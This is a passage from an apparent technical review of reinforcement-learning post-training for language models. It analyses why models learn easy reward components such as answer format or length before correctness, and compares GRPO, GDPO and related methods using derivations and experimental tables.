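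$$\frac{dp_1}{dt} = 2p_1^2(1-p_1)^2 - p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2).$$

The first term has the same form as the rule for separate parameters, and the second comes from the conflict over the shared weight. With the starting values used above, $p_1 = 0.01$ and $p_2 = 0.3$, the first term is about 0.0002 and the second about 0.0021. Because the second is larger, the harder component gets worse until the easier one is nearly perfect and its gradient has become small. By then the harder component is below its starting value. Schaul and colleagues call this a winner-take-all region. They calculate that a policy that starts out poor in both situations has a more than even chance of starting inside such a region.

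They also ran a version with eight situations and eight actions. The policy typically learned the first few components together. After that, most learning curves looked like staircases, with one component learned at each step and each plateau exponentially longer than the last. They suggest that the plateaus lengthen because the last components have been losing ground for the whole run, and because any progress on them has to avoid disturbing what the policy has already learned.

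The account carries over to composite rewards only in part. Its components are separate situations, whereas format and correctness are scores for the same output. Its components also conflict by design, because any change to the shared weight that helps in one situation hurts in the other. Putting an answer in a box doesn't obviously conflict with correct arithmetic, and shared weights can also let progress on one component help another. Schaul and colleagues point out that plateaus are far from universal in deep reinforcement learning. They propose a test for runs where a developer can score the components separately. The developer would check whether some components stall while others improve, then pick up later, and whether the stalls disappear if a separate network learns each component from the same fixed data.

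### Small differences in reward give small gradients

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a more general result, which applies to real network architectures. For a given prompt, the size of the gradient is at most

$$6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the length of the output, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the network's scores respond to its weights, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's outputs. If nearly all of the outputs earn the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even when that reward is poor. A component that the policy satisfies 1% of the time has a standard deviation of about 0.1, compared with 0.46 for one that it satisfies 30% of the time.

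The bound alone is too loose to predict which component the model learns first. It differs between these two components by a factor of less than three, while the actual gradients in the illustration with separate parameters differ by a factor of 21. The experiments are more informative. Razin and colleagues first examined seven text-generation datasets using GPT-2 and T5-base, which are small and old by current standards. Three of the datasets contained many prompts on which the model's outputs all earned about the same low reward. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a passage, the model often continued the passage instead of answering before reward training. Reward training changed the scores less on prompts where the starting rewards varied less.

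Too little sampling could also have caused that pattern, so they designed a second experiment to rule it out. They trained small networks on classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the exact gradient. In the first phase, each example had several acceptable labels, some of them chosen at random. In the second phase, only one label earned a reward. For some examples, the network had not learned to give that label. Reward training made almost no progress on these examples in a reasonable time, although it worked well on the rest. Supervised training on the same labels quickly succeeded on both groups.

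This result bears on the dispute with the first explanation. The new labels were not noticeably harder to learn, since the network learned them quickly with supervised training. But the network rarely produced them at the start, and exact gradients did not remove that obstacle.

Razin and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified linear setting, reward training time grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$, while supervised training takes only about $\ln(1/\sigma)$. For a rare success worth one point, $\sigma^2$ is close to $p$, so the $1/\sigma^2$ bound matches the $1/p_0$ term in the illustration above.

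The remedy was a short phase of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reward training. On NarrativeQA, reward training reached an average training reward of 0.10 alone and 0.54 after SFT. Raising the learning rate, making the sampling more random, and adding a bonus for varied outputs did not help. A higher learning rate enlarges the whole update, so prompts with tiny gradients still contribute almost nothing to it. Running 40% of the usual SFT steps on 1% of the examples was enough for reward training to reach 96% of the reward it reached after the full SFT phase.

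### Changing the starting probability directly

The most direct test of the second explanation keeps the task the same and changes only how often the model already does it. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, did this with a line from the film *Forrest Gump*. A model earned a reward if its output contained the exact line, with a penalty for rambling. The researchers used some models unchanged. For others, they first raised the line's probability with SFT on data in which one example in five was the line.

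| Model | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, unchanged | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, unchanged | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, raised | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, unchanged | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, raised | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, unchanged | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B, raised | 42.8% | 100.0% |

Reciting a fixed sentence is a very simple task, since the same output is always right. But the unchanged Qwen3-8B, the largest model in the group, learned nothing because it didn't produce the sentence in the first place. Qwen2-7B produced it occasionally at first and, after about 40 steps with little visible progress, came to produce it almost always. The simplicity of the task alone can't explain this difference.

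Besides raising the line's probability, SFT may have helped the models with the line in other ways. The comparison within each model is still striking, and Qwen2-7B succeeded without this preparation. The researchers also fine-tuned all four models to avoid the line, and in each one its probability fell to zero and stayed there.

Evidence from ordinary reasoning tasks is less controlled but supports the same explanation. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compared models' next-token probabilities before and after reward training, given the same preceding text. The largest differences were at the start of the response, where training made certain short openings more probable. Starting the untrained model's response with one of these openings also improved its answers. For Qwen3-14B, 300 steps of reward training added little accuracy beyond what the opening alone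 provided. Much of what looked like new reasoning ability was therefore already present in the untrained model, but the model seldom chose the openings that led to it.

### Where starting probability is not enough

The growth rule assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and unrelated outputs. Exact gradients seem the least serious of these simplifications, since Shang and colleagues saw similar trends when they repeated their simulations with sampled outputs.

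The assumption about unrelated outputs matters more. Their full formula for the growth of a score has an extra term for every other output $z$, equal to $\pi(z)A(z)$ times a measure of how similar the two outputs are inside the network. Suppose the best and mediocre outputs in the worked case have a similarity of 0.1, where identical outputs have 1. The best output's score then gains about 0.029 from the mediocre output's success, roughly 18 times what it gains from its own. If the similarity were −0.1, its score would fall instead. Even a slight relationship with a common output can therefore outweigh the effect of a rare output's starting probability.

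Working with a single prompt also leaves out how training on one prompt affects others. Updates for the box push the policy in the same direction on every prompt, whereas a right answer to one problem may do little for the next. Two components with the same starting probability could therefore rise at very different speeds, with the simpler and more uniform one rising faster. Simplicity would then affect reward training in a way the growth rule doesn't capture.

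Shang and colleagues say that starting probability is not the only factor. When they trained language models on pairs of writing constraints, both constraints in some pairs rose quickly despite starting far apart. Clay and colleagues' results also suggest that other factors matter. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. It began with 3.9% correct, slightly above Qwen2-7B's starting rate on the film line, but a reward for the right answer alone raised it only to 10.2%. The comparison is rough because the models differ and the 3.9% comes from only 128 samples. Still, if only starting probability mattered, we would expect similar results on the two tasks.

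The same maths problem also shows that a model can learn a solution with a low starting probability if the reward divides it into steps. Clay and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one that gave credit for each of five intermediate steps, as judged by another language model. Accuracy then rose from 3.9% to 92.2%. Some of the successful solutions combined steps differently from the worked solution that the researchers had used for SFT in other runs. This result is compatible with the growth rule if the individual steps were much more common than the complete solution, because the reward could then strengthen each step separately. But it means that what counts as a component, and therefore its starting probability, depends on how the reward divides up the task.

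## Third explanation: the way rewards are combined sets the order

Models that learn to call tools can learn the format last. A tool call is a structured request to an outside program, and the model has to put its reasoning, the call and its reply inside the right tags. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on this task using GRPO and a reward with two components, correctness and format. The correctness score rose until around steps 25 to 30, then levelled off. The format score stayed near zero during that rise and climbed only afterwards, even though a few lines of code can check the tags.

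Unlike the reward for boxed answers, this one scored correctness from −3 to 3, with partial credit for the right tool name, parameter names and values. Format earned either one point or none. According to the third explanation, the order comes from choices such as the scale of each component, the partial credit it gives, and what the algorithm does with the scores before it updates the model. If so, a developer could change the order without changing the model or the task.

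The example isn't conclusive, because the format was also rare at the start, so the second explanation would also predict a late rise. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, used the same task and found that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct produced the correct format only 4.7% of the time before reward training. Experiments that change only the algorithm are a better test.

### What GRPO loses by adding the rewards first

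Because GRPO compares only total scores within a group, two outputs with the same total get the same advantage, whichever components they satisfied. Liu and colleagues, a team at NVIDIA, proposed an alternative called group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO). It normalizes each component $k$ separately and adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_{k,1}, \ldots, r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1}, \ldots, r_{k,G})}$$

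A last step rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of components.

Suppose the maths model again writes eight outputs for one problem. This time only one output is right, and its answer isn't in a box, but the checker is lenient enough to find it. The GDPO column leaves out the batch rescaling.

| Number of outputs | Box | Correct | Total reward | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
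|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | 1 | +0.77 | +1.65 |
| 4 | yes | no | 1 | +0.77 | +0.62 |
| 3 | no | no | 0 | −1.29 | −1.38 |

GRPO gives the right answer the same advantage as the boxed wrong ones, while GDPO gives it a larger one, because right answers are rarer in this group than boxes and normalization gives rarer successes a larger advantage. If the policy satisfies a component with probability $p$, a success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ on that component, which is about 1.5 at 30% and about 10 at 1%. But the boxed wrong answers still have a positive advantage overall, so GDPO also makes them more likely at this stage.

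*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes two more problems with normalizing the total reward. The component with the largest scale can account for most of the spread, and so for most of the advantage. If one component tends to fall when another rises, the total may hardly vary, and dividing by its small standard deviation then turns noise into large advantages.

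The division also removes information about how far apart two totals are. In a group of two outputs, totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2. Some versions of GRPO, including the one used for DeepSeek-V3.2, omit the division. Larger gaps between totals then give larger advantages, but outputs with equal totals still get equal advantages.

### Tool calls and maths under GDPO

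Liu and colleagues compared these methods on tool calling. They trained models for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four outputs per prompt, and tested them on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard benchmark. They averaged the trained models' results over five runs.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | none | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
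| | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | none | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The 0% result is the best evidence in these experiments for the third explanation. Without the division, the smaller model reached nearly the same accuracy as under ordinary GRPO but never learned the format. The model, data and reward components were the same, so removing one term from the formula was enough to stop the model from learning one of those components.

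The likely reason is the difference in scale. When four outputs tie on correctness and only one has the right format, that output's total is one point higher than the others. Ordinary GRPO divides by the group's small standard deviation, which gives the well-formatted output an advantage of +1.73. Without the division, its advantage is only +0.75, while groups that differ on correctness can produce advantages several times larger.

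Replacing GRPO with GDPO made much less difference. On the smaller model, format rose by about four percentage points and accuracy by less than three, and the gains on the larger model were smaller still.

The maths experiments gave one point for a correct answer and one for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small model distilled from R1, learned the length limit first under both GRPO and GDPO. It earned nearly the full length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered more under GDPO than under GRPO, where it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

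On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), this model's accuracy was 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. GDPO also beat GRPO on AIME with the two other models, but all three models were less accurate after GDPO than before training. GDPO reduced the damage from learning the easy component first, but the model still learned that component first.

### Changing the weights or making the easy reward conditional

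When an easy component dominates, developers often lower its weight. Liu and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1-7B, lowering the weight on length while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. The share of AIME answers over the length limit moved by at most 1.3 percentage points at weights of 0.75 and 0.5, and rose clearly only at 0.25. Similarly, in the illustration with separate parameters, only a very large change in weight closed the gap.

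The other remedy was to award the length point only if the answer was also correct.

| Length point goes to | Training | AIME accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| — | none | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Short and correct answers only | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Short and correct answers only | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

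With this condition, the model no longer quickly shortened its answers at the start of training, and correctness dipped only slightly before recovering. GDPO with the condition was the only combination that raised AIME accuracy above its starting level. Longer answers alone can't explain the improvement, because GRPO with the condition allowed even more of them but was less accurate. Liu and colleagues also found that changing the length weight had a more predictable effect with the condition in place.

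### The two-component example under other update rules

We can also use that illustration to see how much of the order comes from the update rule. Under the plain gradient, each component's parameter $\theta$ moves at the rate $p(1-p)$. The hard component starts at $p = 0.01$ and takes 30 times as long to reach one half as the easy one, which starts at $p = 0.3$.

GDPO divides each component's reward by its standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The parameter then moves at the rate $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Multiplying by $p(1-p)$, as before, gives

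$$\frac{dp}{dt} = [p(1-p)]^{3/2}, \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{2(1-2p_0)}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}}.$$

For the easy component, this is $0.8/0.458$, or about 1.7. For the hard one, it is $1.96/0.0995$, or about 19.7, which is about 11 times as long.

GRPO divides both components by the standard deviation of their total, which starts at about 0.47, almost all of it due to the easy component. The hard component's parameter therefore moves at 0.021 under GRPO, compared with 0.099 under GDPO. As the easy component saturates, the shared denominator shrinks and GRPO's updates become more like GDPO's. Numerical integration gives half-times of about 1.8 and 31.

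Another rule takes the best possible step at a fixed price for moving away from the current policy, measured by KL divergence. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, give the solution, which has the same form as the policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty. With $\eta$ as the size of the step, it multiplies the odds of satisfying a one-point component by $e^\eta$ and so adds $\eta$ to $\theta$, whatever the current probability. If $\theta$ rises by one per unit of time, then

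$$t_{1/2} = \ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}.$$

This gives 0.85 for the easy component and 4.6 for the hard one, a ratio of 5.4. The step is idealized because it raises the probability of all successful outputs, even those the policy never samples. It also measures distance from the current policy at every step, whereas a KL penalty measures it from the starting model and can leave a permanent gap.

| Update rule | Easy component | Hard component | Ratio |
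|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3.6 | 108 | 30 |
| Normalized total (GRPO) | 1.8 | 31 | 17.5 |
| Each component normalized (GDPO) | 1.7 | 19.7 | 11 |
| Idealized KL-regularized step | 0.85 | 4.6 | 5.4 |

The units of time differ between rows, so only the ratios are comparable. The model learns the easy component first under every rule, but the gap shrinks by a factor of more than five. The gap that remains under the idealized step comes only from the starting points. Both parameters then move at the same speed, but the hard one has to reach zero from −4.6 and the easy one from −0.85.

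Making the easy reward conditional changes the result much more. If a box earns a point only when the answer is correct, the average reward becomes $p_h + p_h p_e$, where $p_h$ and $p_e$ are the probabilities of the hard and easy components. This multiplies the gradient on the easy component by $p_h$, which starts at 0.01. Under the plain gradient, both probabilities reach one half after roughly 80 units of time. The gap closes mainly because the easy component takes 22 times as long to get there, although the hard one also gets there about a quarter sooner.

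### Giving each reward to the tokens that earned it

Like GRPO, GDPO applies a single advantage to every token in an output. If a tool call has perfect arguments but a missing tag, the format penalty applies to the argument tokens too. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MRTPO, a method for directing each reward component's advantage mainly to the tokens that matter for it.

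After the model has written an output, MRTPO feeds the same text through it in two contexts. One contains everything the scoring programs use, such as the required format and the reference call. The other leaves out the information for one component. If removing the format instructions strongly changes the model's prediction at a token, that token is relevant to format. With $q_t$ as the size of this change at token $t$ and $\bar{q}$ as its average over the output, the component's advantage at that token is multiplied by

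$$w_t = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_t}{\bar{q}}.$$

Zhai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, so half of the advantage is distributed by relevance and the other half stays evenly spread. The weights average to one, so the output's total credit doesn't change.

On tool calling with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the difference appeared almost at once.

| Method | Correct format after 10 steps | Median steps to a format reward of 0.8 |
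|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4% | 34 |
| GDPO | 2% | 19 |
| MRTPO | 97% | 13 |

The format rule's simplicity and starting probability were the same across the methods, so neither can explain the gap. The way rewards are combined clearly affects how late the model learns the format. The results are weaker evidence that it determines which component is learned first, because correctness rose early under all three methods. MRTPO's tool-calling accuracy was also close to GDPO's by the end of training.

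It seems to matter which tokens get the credit, not just that the credit is uneven. In a separate experiment on writing database queries, MRTPO reached 73.2% accuracy and GDPO 71.6%. When Zhai and colleagues shuffled the same weights among the tokens, accuracy fell to 71.0%. The method has a limit, since a reward for brevity depends on the whole output rather than on particular tokens.

Liang and colleagues go further and avoid combining the rewards in a single update. Their method, PRISM, trains a version of the policy for each component, plus one that learns what to avoid. The versions share one network and differ in a short learned prefix. PRISM combines their predictions when generating text. Before training, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B never used the required format on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. After training, it used the format 17% of the time with GRPO, 26% with GDPO and 81%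 with PRISM. Accuracy was 33% with PRISM and 28–29% with the other two. This suggests that much of the delay in learning format came from combining the rewards, although PRISM changes too many things at once to isolate the cause.

### Shifting weight as components saturate

With fixed weights, a component can keep influencing training after the model has nearly mastered it, and GDPO can make this worse. If seven of eight outputs have a box, the eighth gets −2.65 for format, which is as large as the bonus for a right answer when it is the only one among eight. He and colleagues point out that with graded scores, even trivial differences between outputs grow to full size in this way.

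Their remedy, stage-aware dynamic weighting (SAW), weights each component according to its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For an all-or-nothing component, this is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, so the weight falls as the model improves. Multiplying this weight by GDPO's rate of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ gives $1-p$, apart from a scaling factor shared by all components. Schaul and colleagues derived the same factor for supervised learning. In the two-component example, the hard component's parameter would initially move 1.4 times as fast as the easy one's, but the easy component would still reach one half first because it starts closer to that level.

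In the tool-calling runs, adding SAW to GRPO made the format score rise sharply once correctness had levelled off, and the format score reached its plateau sooner. Correctness rose at about the same pace with or without SAW. Final accuracy rose slightly, from 32.6% to 33.5% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that computes a separate gradient for each reward component and raises the weight of components whose gradients are large or point in the same direction as the others. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, starting from equal weights. The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of what it lost went to accuracy, whose weight kept growing.

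How much each objective improved didn't simply track its weight. With GRPO, average accuracy over the best checkpoints was 83.6%, the same as with the best fixed weights. The clearest gain was in conciseness, even though it had lost weight: answers averaged 650 tokens instead of more than 830. With REINFORCE, an older policy gradient method, accuracy did improve, from at most 76.4% to 80.2%. He and colleagues found that the approach lengthened each training step by 159–189%, while SAW added less than 3%.

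A larger share of the update doesn't guarantee faster learning, either. Wu, Samanta and colleagues trained models on several tasks at once and measured each task's gradient in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2026). Simple arithmetic had squared gradients up to 33 times larger than those of harder maths problems, but it improved least in the second half of training. Neither rewards nor advantages explained the imbalance. These were separate tasks, not components of one reward, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about predicting the order of learning from advantages alone.

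### Where normalizing each component failed

Verma tried normalizing each reward component separately when training a search agent, a four-billion-parameter model that looks up information before answering. The five components were overlap with the reference answer, support from the retrieved text, and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. None of the four runs did better than an earlier run that combined the components into one score and rewarded good search behaviour only when the answer was correct.

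Verma attributes this to correlation between the reward components. An agent that searches well tends to find better support for its answers, but it also incurs a larger penalty for searching. Normalizing these scores separately could produce updates that partly cancel. Verma also argues that making the behaviour rewards depend on correctness had already solved the problem that separate normalization was meant to address.

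Correlated reward components would produce conflicting updates only if they trade off against each other, as support and search cost do. If answer quality and support rise together, their advantages point the same way. Verma's notes on individual runs suggest a simpler cause, that the correctness signal was diluted. If all five components count equally after normalization, correctness supplies only a fifth of the combined signal, and minor penalties can have as much influence as a wrong answer.

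The four runs are limited evidence against GDPO itself. Verma developed this version independently of NVIDIA's, and only the first run used plain normalization of the five components. No best score was recorded for that run. The second run was unstable, the third ran out of memory at about step 213, and the fourth, which used a more elaborate scheme, had learned nothing by about step 250. Liu and colleagues' successes used only two or three components, so the benefit may not carry over to rewards with many minor components.

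## Which explanation fits the most direct experiment on language models

Runs that reward a boxed answer alongside correctness can't show why a model learns to box its answer first, because boxing is easy in every sense. In *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance*, Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared several output formats that differ in how much a model has to write around its answer. They conclude, as a law, that reward training satisfies the simplest component of the reward first. Their learning curves follow that order, but it is much less clear that simplicity is the reason, because the simplest format was probably also the most common one before training.

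### Models, tasks and scoring

Sanyal and colleagues trained Gemma-3 (with 4 and 12 billion parameters), Qwen-2.5 7B, Llama-3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and a Yi model on maths, programming, logic puzzles and planning. They used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation; DAPO, another descendant of GRPO; and REINFORCE++, a modern version of REINFORCE. Their hyperparameter table lists the same type of loss for GRPO and DAPO, with only a slightly looser clip for DAPO, so agreement between those two is weaker evidence than it first seems.

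A correct boxed answer scored 3 points, and a wrong or unreadable one scored −5. In the first experiment, a valid format scored 3 points and an invalid one scored −4. The advantages depend on the difference between success and failure, which was 8 points for correctness and 7 for format.

### Free choice of format

The baseline reward accepted only one layout, with reasoning in thinking tags followed by a boxed answer in answer tags. The alternative reward also accepted alternating blocks of thinking and answering, or an answer block alone. Sanyal and colleagues expected the models to think at length on hard problems and skip the thinking on easy ones. They report that in every run the models ended up writing only the answer block.

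Across six models and four tasks, accuracy was lower with the free format than with the strict one in 21 of 24 comparisons. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Qwen-2.5 7B scored 85.5% with the free format and 92.4% with the strict one. Sanyal and colleagues don't list the untrained models' scores, so we can't tell whether training with the free format lowered accuracy or just raised it less than training with the strict format did.

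Qwen sometimes still reasons after dropping the thinking tags. In one sample output, it defines its variables and works through a problem about a ship inside the answer tags. In another, it reasons about a circle there. The third sample gives only a number.

The scoring may also have favoured the short format. Thinking raised Qwen's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, which added about 0.55 points of reward per output, while a formatting mistake subtracted 7. If thinking made a mistake in the tags even 8 percentage points more likely, answering directly would have received more reward. Sanyal and colleagues don't report how often such mistakes happened.

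*GDEPO* (2026) shows more generally that a correct output can receive a negative advantage when a reward adds correctness to other components. In a group of five outputs under this scoring, one might be correct but have a broken tag (−1 point), one correct and valid (6 points), and three wrong but valid (−2 points each). The average is −0.2, so the correct answer with the broken tag scores below average and training makes it less likely.

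The prompt may also have mattered. It told the model it could think if it was "not comfortable answering the question", which presents thinking as the exception. The researchers consider this wording neutral, but it probably made answer-only outputs more common from the start.

### Three nested formats

The next experiment rewarded three formats at once, and each earned the same number of points.

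| Format | What the output must contain |
|---|---|
| Box | A boxed answer |
| Answer tags | A boxed answer between answer tags |
| Full format | A thinking block, then a boxed answer between answer tags |

Sanyal and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B with each of the three algorithms. The box score levelled off within 200 to 300 steps. The score for answer tags began to rise steeply only as the box score was levelling off.

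The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the models learned the full format. According to the introduction, they never did. The results section says the score for the full format rose last, after the models had made substantial progress on the answer tags. But a highlighted passage in the same section says that training converged on the minimally compliant structure, which would be false if the models had learned the full format.

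A more basic problem is that the order of the curves is not evidence for simplicity bias, because the formats are nested. Every output in the full format also has valid answer tags, and every output with valid answer tags also has a box. So whatever drives the learning, the success rate for the box can't be lower than the rate for the tags at any step, and the rate for the tags can't be lower than the rate for the full format. A model that learned the full format all at once would produce three identical curves, and no model could produce them in reverse order.

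The second curve stays low until the first levels off, and Sanyal and colleagues treat this delay as their main evidence. Nesting doesn't force the delay, but a difference in starting probability can create the same appearance. Suppose that boxes start at 30% and answer tags at 5%, with separate parameters and the plain gradient. When boxes reach 90%, the tags are still at about 17%. If the tags earn points only in an output that also has a box, as in this experiment, the model is adding them to only about 10% of its boxed answers by then. On a chart, the model would seem to have finished learning the box before starting on the tags.

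The rewards may have been less equal than they look. According to the appendix, all the experiments rewarded both format and correctness, and the checker treated an answer without a box as wrong. In that case, the model needed the box to earn both the format points and the 8 extra points for a right answer. The correctness reward did not depend on the answer tags or the thinking block.

### A larger reward for the hardest format

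Sanyal and colleagues then set the rewards at 1 point for the box, 2 for the answer tags and 4 for the full format. The models still learned the box first. They made little progress on the other two formats for the first 150 to 200 steps, then improved on both at almost the same time.

The researchers interpret this as resistance to a fourfold incentive. But the penalty for missing a format was 4 points in every case, so success and failure differed by 5, 6 and 8 points, and the full format had only 1.6 times the weight of the box. In the illustration with separate parameters, the hard component needed about 30 times the weight to catch up. Nesting would also have kept the box's success rate at least as high as the others' under any weights.

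The change in the other two curves is more informative. The answer tags rose before the full format when the rewards were equal, but the gap between them nearly disappeared when the rewards were unequal. Qwen under GRPO and Llama under REINFORCE++ appear in both experiments, so for those pairs only the rewards changed, not the simplicity of the formats or the models' starting point. If the curves are typical, the size of the rewards affected the order, which supports the third explanation.

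### One format at a time

In the last format experiment, Sanyal and colleagues removed the nesting by rewriting the three rules so that no output could satisfy more than one. They gave each rule the same reward. In every run, the model settled on the box format, while the scores for the other two stayed flat. The researchers call this an "unconfounded" demonstration of a preference for the easiest format.

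The result still doesn't separate the effect of simplicity from that of starting probability. The appendix doesn't give starting rates, but the flat curves for the other two rules imply that their rates were close to zero. Once almost every output satisfies the box rule, almost none can satisfy either of the others, so their scores would have fallen as the box took over if they had started much higher. Sanyal and colleagues also write that the models never explored these formats.

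The vanishing gradients that Razin and colleagues described would then keep both scores flat. Using groups of only five outputs worsens the problem, because if a format starts with a probability of 1%, only about one group in 20 would contain both outputs that use it and outputs that don't.

*CIGPO* (2026) reports an extreme case in a search agent with 3 billion parameters. By steps 150 to 200 of GRPO training, all its outputs had broken or missing tags. At step 200 the average reward was −2, the minimum, and the policy-gradient loss was zero, so there was no signal to help the agent recover.

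The full format may have been so rare, even though the prompt in this experiment asked for it, because the rules were strict. The rule for the full format did not allow even a line break between the closing thinking tag and the opening answer tag, though the baseline rule in the first experiment had allowed one. The rule for answer tags required the whole output to be a single answer block. But the box rule accepted any text that ended with a boxed answer, including pages of reasoning. The box format, which was called the easiest, was also by far the least restrictive, so the experiment gives no reason to think that the models were avoiding thought.

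### The KL penalty and the late shortcut

Sanyal and colleagues also asked how far a model had to move from its starting policy to adopt the answer-only format. They used the free-format reward again and compared runs with KL penalty weights of 0.1 and 0.3. Over 250 steps, the run with the weaker penalty moved further from the starting model, earned more reward and produced shorter outputs. In a longer run with Qwen-2.5 7B, the KL divergence and reward rose sharply at about step 600, and the outputs suddenly became much shorter.

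The researchers conclude that the shortcut requires a large, decisive move away from what the model learned in pretraining. This is compatible with the second explanation, which is about which behaviour grows fastest, because strengthening an existing behaviour can still move a model far from its starting point. To make a policy always satisfy a format with starting probability $p_0$, training has to move it by a KL divergence of at least $-\ln p_0$. This is about 1.2 for a format that starts at 30% and 4.6 for one that starts at 1%. By the same measure, Qwen2-7B moved by at least 3.3 when it learned the film line in Clay and colleagues' experiment.

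The growth rule also predicts a long plateau followed by a rapid rise for a behaviour that is rare at first. The delay is harder to reconcile with the simplicity explanation. An answer block needs only an opening and a closing tag around the answer, yet Qwen took about 600 steps to settle on it.

The size of the move is hard to judge because Sanyal and colleagues don't give a unit for the divergence, which reaches only about 0.08 to 0.10 on the charts. Training software often reports an average per token, which would add up to a substantial change over a few hundred tokens. If the figure is instead for a whole output, a format could have become universal at a divergence of 0.08 only if about 92% of outputs had used it at the start.

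The effect of the penalty also fits an account based on starting probability. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a policy that initially gives a second-best response twice the probability of the best one. Training first widens this gap, even as the average reward rises. The best response can catch up only if the KL penalty is small enough.

In Sanyal and colleagues' comparison, the penalty probably affected the speed of learning more than the final outcome. With a 7-point reward difference for a valid format and a penalty weight of 0.3, the best trade-off between reward and penalty would multiply the odds of a valid format by $e^{7/0.3}$, or more than ten billion. The run with the stronger penalty had probably just learned less by step 250. Neither run had finished learning. Average rewards stayed roughly between −8 and −4, and at −4 no more than about 70%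 of outputs could have had a valid format.

In the longer run, the reward jumped to around 2, which is possible only if at least about half the answers were correct. The model had evidently not given up correctness for format. Sanyal and colleagues attribute the jump to format alone, but under their scoring, a policy with perfect format and no right answers would average −2.

### Comparing the predictions

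The table uses a strict version of simplicity bias, in which the simpler format comes first regardless of reward. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives a less strict theory, in which training can favour a simpler policy over the best one if the reduction in complexity outweighs the lost reward. Under that theory, larger rewards can change the outcome.

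| Result | Simplicity | Starting probability | How the rewards combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice ends in an answer block alone | Yes | Yes, if it was the most common valid format | Yes, if thinking causes enough formatting mistakes |
| Equal nested rewards: box, tags, full format | Yes | Yes | Yes, since tags pay only with a box |
| Larger reward for the full format: it rises with the tags | No, the gap should remain | No, if the weights have little effect | Yes |
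| Exclusive formats: only the box rises | Yes | Yes, if the others were almost absent | No preference, since the rewards are equal |
| The shortcut appears late | No, it should come early | Yes, if it was rare at first | No clear prediction |

Starting probability fits most of these results, but only with assumptions about the starting rates, which the researchers didn't report. It is also unclear whether the answer-only format was both rare enough to take 600 steps and still more common than the other valid formats. The rewards seem to explain why the two harder formats rose together. Simplicity may also have contributed, but it isn't needed to explain any of the results.

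All three algorithms added the rewards together before computing advantages, so comparing them doesn't rule out the third explanation. The comparison didn't include methods such as GDPO, which normalize each component separately. A run that first made the three formats equally common would be more informative than a run with another algorithm.

### Models that can choose whether to think

Reward training can also push models towards longer formats. In *ARM* (2025), researchers gave a model four ways to respond: a direct answer, short reasoning, code or long reasoning. They first taught it all four by supervised fine-tuning, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. Under GRPO with a reward for accuracy alone, the model increasingly used long reasoning, which was the most accurate option. Once a model can produce several formats, training can therefore favour a more accurate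 format over a simpler one.

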